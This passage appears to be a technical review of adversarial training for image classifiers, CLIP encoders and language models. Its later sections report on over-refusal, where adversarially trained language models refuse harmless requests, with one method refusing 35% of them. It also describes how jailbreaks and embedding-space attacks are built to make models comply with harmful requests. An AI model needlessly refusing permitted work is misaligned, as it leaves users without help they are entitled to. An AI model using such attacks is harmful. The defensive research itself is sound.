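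Both accuracies rise with scale, so this is a real gain. It is hard to say how much extra standard error remains. The best network is 2.3 points below an ordinary WRN-28-10, but the WRN-28-10 was not trained on the generated images. A standard network of the same size as the best one, trained on the same 300 million images, might do better than 96.0%, just as standard self-training benefited from unlabelled photographs.

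Training the best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Under the scaling law, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with generated images as good as real ones. Matching human performance, which is also about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of 2024. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude, but even if it is off by a large factor, simply scaling up training won't solve the problem.

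### Images whose correct label changes within ε

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong, or that some attacked images no longer have a recognisable correct answer. Bartoldson's group looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

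The people were right on about 64% of the altered images. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts. Their accuracy on the altered images was about 25% lower than on the originals, so the attack confused them too.

The group counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. Most of these were ambiguous, with no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced something that looked like another class. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

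This affects standard error as well as the benchmark. If a change within ε can turn a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a deer, PGD training trains the network to label that deer a horse, and it may then mislabel unaltered deer too. In preliminary tests, the group found that attacks during training also create such images. So part of the conflict between standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may come from a perturbation set that is too large for some of its pictures. At least at 8/255, this also weakens Raghunathan's argument that people are already accurate and robust classifiers.

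The study tested only three people, all members of the research team. They made mistakes on more than a tenth of the originals, which would account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points that separate them from a perfect score. But the attack targeted the network and not the people, so 90.5% isn't a measure of human robustness. An attack designed for human eyes might cause more mistakes.

### Combining or modifying finished networks

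Some remedies don't change how networks are trained. MixedNUTS runs a standard and a robust network on every image and mixes their probabilities. It has the smallest gap in standard accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in *VanillaBench*. Its standard accuracy is 95.2%, 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model.

Suppose there are two labels, and the mixture gives the robust network's probabilities a weight of 0.6 and the standard network's a weight of 0.4. If an attack makes the standard network give the wrong label a probability of 100%, the mixture is still right if the robust network gives the correct label more than 83%. On an unaltered image where the standard network gives the correct label 100%, the mixture is wrong only if the robust network gives the wrong label more than 83%. The mixture therefore works best if the robust network is very confident when it is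 right and unsure when it is wrong. Adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident even when they are right, so MixedNUTS rescales the robust network's scores before mixing them.

The user of a mixture has to store both networks and run both for every answer. A fair test must attack the mixture as a whole, with gradients that pass through both networks. A very confident standard network can make those gradients vanish, so a mixture tested with AutoAttack also needs to be tested with an attack designed for mixtures.

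MeanSparse adds almost no computation, since it only replaces values close to their average with that average in a trained network. *MeanSparse* tests the method with a custom attack that penalises changes to the values the operation affects. On a ResNet-18, this attack was stronger than 50-step PGD, by a wider margin when MeanSparse replaced more values, but the paper reports that a significant gain in robustness remained. On the leading CIFAR-10 network, standard accuracy was practically unchanged at 93.6%, but the gain in robustness disappeared under the better-suited attack listed by RobustBench.

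### Training for random changes

Many systems face noise and wear more often than attackers. *PRBench* compares adversarial training with methods that train on random changes, which take much less computation to generate. It measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random change leaves a correct answer correct. PGD training scores highest. With changes of up to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 8/255, its correct answers stay correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.1% after training on uniform random noise and 97.6% after standard training. *PRBench* suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to handle random changes.

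But the measure leaves out every image that the network gets wrong to begin with, and PGD training adds many of those. Multiplying by standard accuracy gives the share of all test images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly both before and after a random change:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Right before and after random changes up to 0.03 | The same, up to 0.12 |
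|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

Under small random changes, even standard training is about 9 percentage points more accurate than PGD training, which catches up only when the noise is much stronger. Training on Gaussian noise does as well as PGD training even at that noise level, with 79.6% accuracy (last column), and its standard accuracy is 93.3%. Noise training therefore avoids nearly all of the increase in standard error if the threat really is random, but it offers no protection against an attacker who chooses the change.

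AT-PR is a form of adversarial training that also aims for robustness to random changes. It runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples. It takes 160 seconds per epoch, compared with 30 for PGD training. KL-PGD has higher standard and AutoAttack accuracy than AT-PR, and takes 27 seconds per epoch.

### The remedies side by side

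Numbers in brackets are percentage-point changes from PGD training in the same comparison or, for MeanSparse, from the same network without it. The networks and attacks differ between rows, so the changes are more informative than the levels. The scaled-up network has no matching baseline.

| Remedy | Extra data | Extra compute | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
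| TRADES, WRN-28-10 | None | About a sixth more per update | 85.4% (−2.1) | 51.9% (+0.9) | AutoAttack |
| KL-PGD, ResNet-18 | None | None | 87.6% (+3.7) | 44.8% (−1.6) | AutoAttack |
| MMA, PreActResNet-18 | None | A search for each image's margin | 85.5% (+2.0) | 37.2% (−12.7) | AutoAttack |
| RAAT, WRN-28-10 | None | Two attacked variants of each image | 87.5% (no change) | 51.8% (+0.8) | AutoAttack |
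| Robust self-training with PGD, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | A standard network for the pseudo-labels, and a larger training set | 91.8% (+4.5) | 58.5% (+12.7) | 20-step PGD |
| Generated images and scale, WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated images | More than 10²¹ operations in total | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse on that network | None | Almost none | 93.6% (−0.1) | 73.1% (−0.6) | Best known attack |
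| Uniform random noise, ResNet-18 | None | About a tenth of the time of PGD training | 94.2% (+10.3) | 0.0% (−46.3) | AutoAttack |

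## Adversarial training of vision-language and language models

The min–max problem requires only a loss, a perturbation set, and a gradient for the attacker to follow, so it isn't limited to image classifiers. For vision-language models that match images with text, researchers kept the ℓ∞ limit and PGD and changed only the loss. For language models, they also had to change the perturbation set, because words are discrete and can't be shifted by a small amount such as 8/255, as pixel values can.

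### Classifying with CLIP

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, consists of two networks. An image encoder φ turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder ψ does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that each image's embedding is close to its caption's.

To classify a picture x, the user writes a sentence tₖ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

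fₖ(x) = φ(x)·ψ(tₖ) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(tₖ)‖).

This is zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training images for the classes. The similarities serve as class scores, so PGD can attack CLIP as it would an ordinary classifier.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder: TeCoA and FARE

Training CLIP adversarially from scratch is expensive, so the first defences fine-tuned the finished image encoder. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It applies cross-entropy to the similarities and trains on PGD examples made from ImageNet pictures:

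min over φ of Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} −log( e^{f_y(x + δ)} / Σₖ e^{fₖ(x + δ)} ).

This objective is Mądry's min-max problem with image-text similarities in place of class scores. Mao's group reported that robustness rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, pointed out two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains only with the names of ImageNet's classes, which can distort the embeddings of anything else. Its loss also uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on an embedding's length, so training can change the length arbitrarily and harm larger systems that use the whole embedding.

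Their alternative, FARE, uses no labels or sentences. It keeps the embedding of the attacked picture close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gives the unaltered picture:

min over φ of Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

If this loss is small, the embeddings of unaltered pictures have also hardly moved, because the attacker could have chosen to change nothing. The group proved that a picture's similarity to any sentence changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance its embedding moved. For example, if an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its similarities change by at most 0.1. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training.

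They tested both methods on 13 datasets that the fine-tuning hadn't used, with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack:

| Image encoder | Standard accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
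| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

Training at 4/255 lowers standard accuracy by 18.9 points with TeCoA and by 12.0 points with FARE. A test on ImageNet alone would not have shown TeCoA's loss. At 2/255, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%, because it trained on ImageNet's labels, but lowered accuracy on a dataset of car models from 77.9% to 50.1%.

Some of TeCoA's drop in accuracy may come from the fine-tuning rather than the attack. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, note that changing CLIP's weights makes it generalise less well even when the training images are unaltered. FARE's result is easier to interpret because its encoder starts as a copy of the original. Without an attack, the training loss would be zero from the start and training would have nothing to correct. The 12.0 points FARE loses therefore come from the adversarial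 training itself.

Xing's group suspected that ImageNet was the wrong training set. Their method, AdvFLYP, continues CLIP's own kind of training instead. It takes a million captioned images from the web, alters them so that they match the wrong captions, and trains the encoder to match them correctly. Optional penalties limit how far the embeddings and the similarities move. With a smaller encoder and ε = 1/255, averages over 14 datasets were:

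| Image encoder | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, embedding penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP beats TeCoA on both measures, and the embedding penalty adds 3.2 points of standard accuracy without reducing robustness. FARE does worse here than in Schlarmann's tests: it keeps more standard accuracy than TeCoA but is 11 points less robust. This may be partly because Xing's group used two PGD steps in training, while Schlarmann's used ten. The perturbation limit is also very small. At 4/255, AdvFLYP with both penalties classified only 4.0% of images correctly.

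Weak attacks overstate the robustness of vision-language models, as they do for image classifiers. Another fine-tuning method in the comparison, TGA-ZSR, had 37.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack.

### Adversarial pretraining on web data

More recent work trains the image encoder adversarially from the beginning. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP this way on DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images. To save computation, they began with about 5 billion small images and two PGD steps, then moved to fewer, larger images and up to four steps. Training the main model took about a week on a large TPU cluster.

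ΔCLIP classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. OpenAI's CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The 1.8-point difference on unaltered pictures doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is a larger network with different training data, and the comparison lacks a standard network of its size trained on the same images. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, ΔCLIP is 31 points behind OpenAI's model but level with an ordinary CLIP trained on public data. On car models, it is 12 points ahead of OpenAI's.

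Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, came closer to a fair comparison by using an adversarially pretrained encoder of the same size as CLIP's. They put several encoders into LLaVA, a system that feeds image embeddings to a language model so that it can describe pictures and answer questions about them. The caption scores measure agreement with captions that people wrote, and they can exceed 100. The answer scores are percentages. The attack is the strongest one in the study, at 8/255:

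| Encoder and training in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Adversarially pretrained, then adversarial training in LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Original CLIP, then adversarial training in LLaVA | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5% | 0.0% |

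The pretrained encoder loses less performance on unaltered pictures than FARE does and is much more robust. On COCO, one of the two captioning datasets, it scored 120.3 on unaltered pictures, compared with 121.3 for CLIP. Under attack, it scored 53.1, compared with 1.6 for CLIP. The training data still differ, but a difference in size no longer affects the comparison.

The bottom row shows that simply adding PGD to an existing system can fail. Malik's group updated the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, but left the encoder fixed. If a small change to the picture can move a fragile encoder's embedding almost anywhere, the language model can learn little from that embedding and may do best by ignoring the picture, much as Mądry's smallest MNIST networks did. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial training with an ordinary CLIP encoder in LLaVA, and the model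 collapsed.

These methods defend only against attacks on the image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs robust training, and introduces a similar loss for text.

### Why text is harder to attack during training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual attack is a jailbreak, which rewrites a harmful request or adds text to it so that the model complies instead of refusing.

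Adversarial text is harder to find with gradients than adversarial images because tokens are discrete. The gradient at an image predicts the loss on slightly different images, but a small gradient step from the embedding of "cat" gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any token. The number of possible changes is not the main obstacle. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible additions, far fewer than the allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

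Attacks on text have to search among whole tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, report that one common search takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per attack. An earlier training method, R2D2, used this search and saved time by updating its attacks only every few training steps, but it was still very slow.

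### Perturbing embeddings instead

A language model's first layer converts each token into an embedding, and embeddings can change by any amount. Xhonneux's group let the attacker add a change δᵢ to the embedding of every token, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's size, depending on the model. The attack is then nearly the same as PGD on an image:

δ ← δ + α sign(∇_δ log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ)).

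Here x is a harmful request, ŷ is a harmful answer to it, and f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives that answer. This attacker chooses δ to make ŷ more likely, whereas Mądry's chooses it to make the correct label less likely.

The training objective of their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), has three parts:

min over θ of E[ −log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) ] + E[ −log f_θ(yᵤ | xᵤ) ].

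The left-hand average is taken over harmful requests under attack. It rewards a refusal y and penalises the harmful answer ŷ. The right-hand average is taken over ordinary requests xᵤ with good answers yᵤ, without an attack.

The penalty on ŷ needs a cut-off. Lowering a harmful answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the loss by 6.9 but makes hardly any practical difference. Without a cut-off, training could keep reducing the loss in this way.

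Ordinary requests matter more in CAT than unaltered images do in Mądry's method, where a low loss under attack already implies a low loss on the unaltered image. CAT's attacked and ordinary requests are different inputs, so a model that refused everything would satisfy the left-hand part perfectly. A variant called CAPO omits the ordinary requests and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original answers.

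CAT took about 1/299 of the computation of R2D2. But most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, and a real jailbreak may replace or add many whole tokens, so most attacks a user can type are outside the set used in training. CIFAR-10 models are usually trained and tested with the same ε, but here it was unclear whether the robustness would carry over to typed attacks. In Xhonneux's experiments, it largely did. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified transformer, it proves a bound on the error under input attacks, and the bound falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger.

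Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. The attacker changes the values in the model's intermediate layers, and the model learns to behave well despite these changes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) groups it with CAT as a way to avoid searching over tokens, which takes a lot of compute.

### Lost accuracy and needless refusals

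The closest equivalent to standard error in a language model is a combination of lower scores on knowledge tests and refusals of harmless requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, measured both on Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test. WARDEN, the group's addition to CAT, gives more weight to the requests on which the attack works best.

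| Zephyr-7B | Average attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| CAT, published weights | 5.0% | 56.0% | 97.5% |
| CAT, trained again by Zhang's group | 7.5% | 57.1% | 90.0% |
| CAT with WARDEN | 3.9% | 56.7% | 100% |

CAT cuts attack success by about 80 points, averaged over four kinds of attack, and lowers the MMLU score by 2 or 3 points. The average makes CAT look more robust than it is, because the strongest attack still worked on 15.0% of requests with the published weights and 22.5% with the retrained ones.

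Refusing harmless requests can be the bigger drawback. On Llama-3-8B, one version of WARDEN reduced attack success to zero but refused 14 of 40 simple, harmless requests (35%). Another version let 4.5% of attacks succeed and stayed about as useful as CAT.

Each of these tests used 40 requests, so one request changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even zero successes is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

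Knowledge tests can miss a model's refusals of ordinary requests. Xhonneux's group found that earlier studies had tested safety in the chat format that users get, but usefulness without it. When the group used the chat format for ordinary requests too, R2D2 often refused them.

Latent adversarial training can also reduce a model's utility. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that it made Llama 2 resist attacks well but left the model with a utility score of only 0.13, and that CAT also made models noticeably less useful. The paper proposes a competing method, so its baselines may have been tuned less carefully.

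These losses aren't directly comparable to the 7.9 points that Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost. That figure measures errors on the same task and images that the attack targets. A three-point loss on MMLU reflects errors on exam questions that nobody attacked, while attack success is measured by harmful answers to a separate set of requests. The language models also had only a short round of adversarial fine-tuning after their main training, while Mądry's network trained on adversarial examples throughout. The zero-shot figures for CLIP are closer to a measure of standard error, but they are averages over many datasets and often use a smaller ε.

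### One layer among several

Adversarial training is still the default defence for image encoders in research. Xing's group calls it the standard way to train a robust model from scratch, and the methods that compete with TeCoA are mostly variations on it. But vision-language models aren't built with it by default. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, both open systems, use the original CLIP encoder, which has no protection against adversarial attacks.

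A robust encoder also prevents only some harmful answers. Schlarmann's group gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, each with a picture. With the original encoder, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 requests when the picture was unaltered and 24 when the attacker had changed it by up to 16/255. With FARE, the numbers were 13 and 15. FARE prevented most of the additional harmful answers caused by the attack, but did not reduce the number given without one. The group calls this test preliminary because better attacks may follow.

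Defences that need less compute than adversarial training can help against some attackers. Malik's group found that adding random noise to the input images of an undefended LLaVA restored much of its performance, even when the attacker knew about the noise. It did not protect against attackers who could adapt fully to the defence.

The case for calling adversarial training the default is weaker for language models. The 2026 paper on in-context learning counts it among the most effective defences against jailbreaks, but Zhang's group treats it as one defence to combine with others, such as a second model that guards the first during use. The group's description seems better, because the strongest attack still succeeded in more than a tenth of cases on Zephyr-7B. The evidence comes from academic experiments on open models with 2 to 8 billion weights, so it doesn't show how much commercial developers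 rely on adversarial training in their largest systems.
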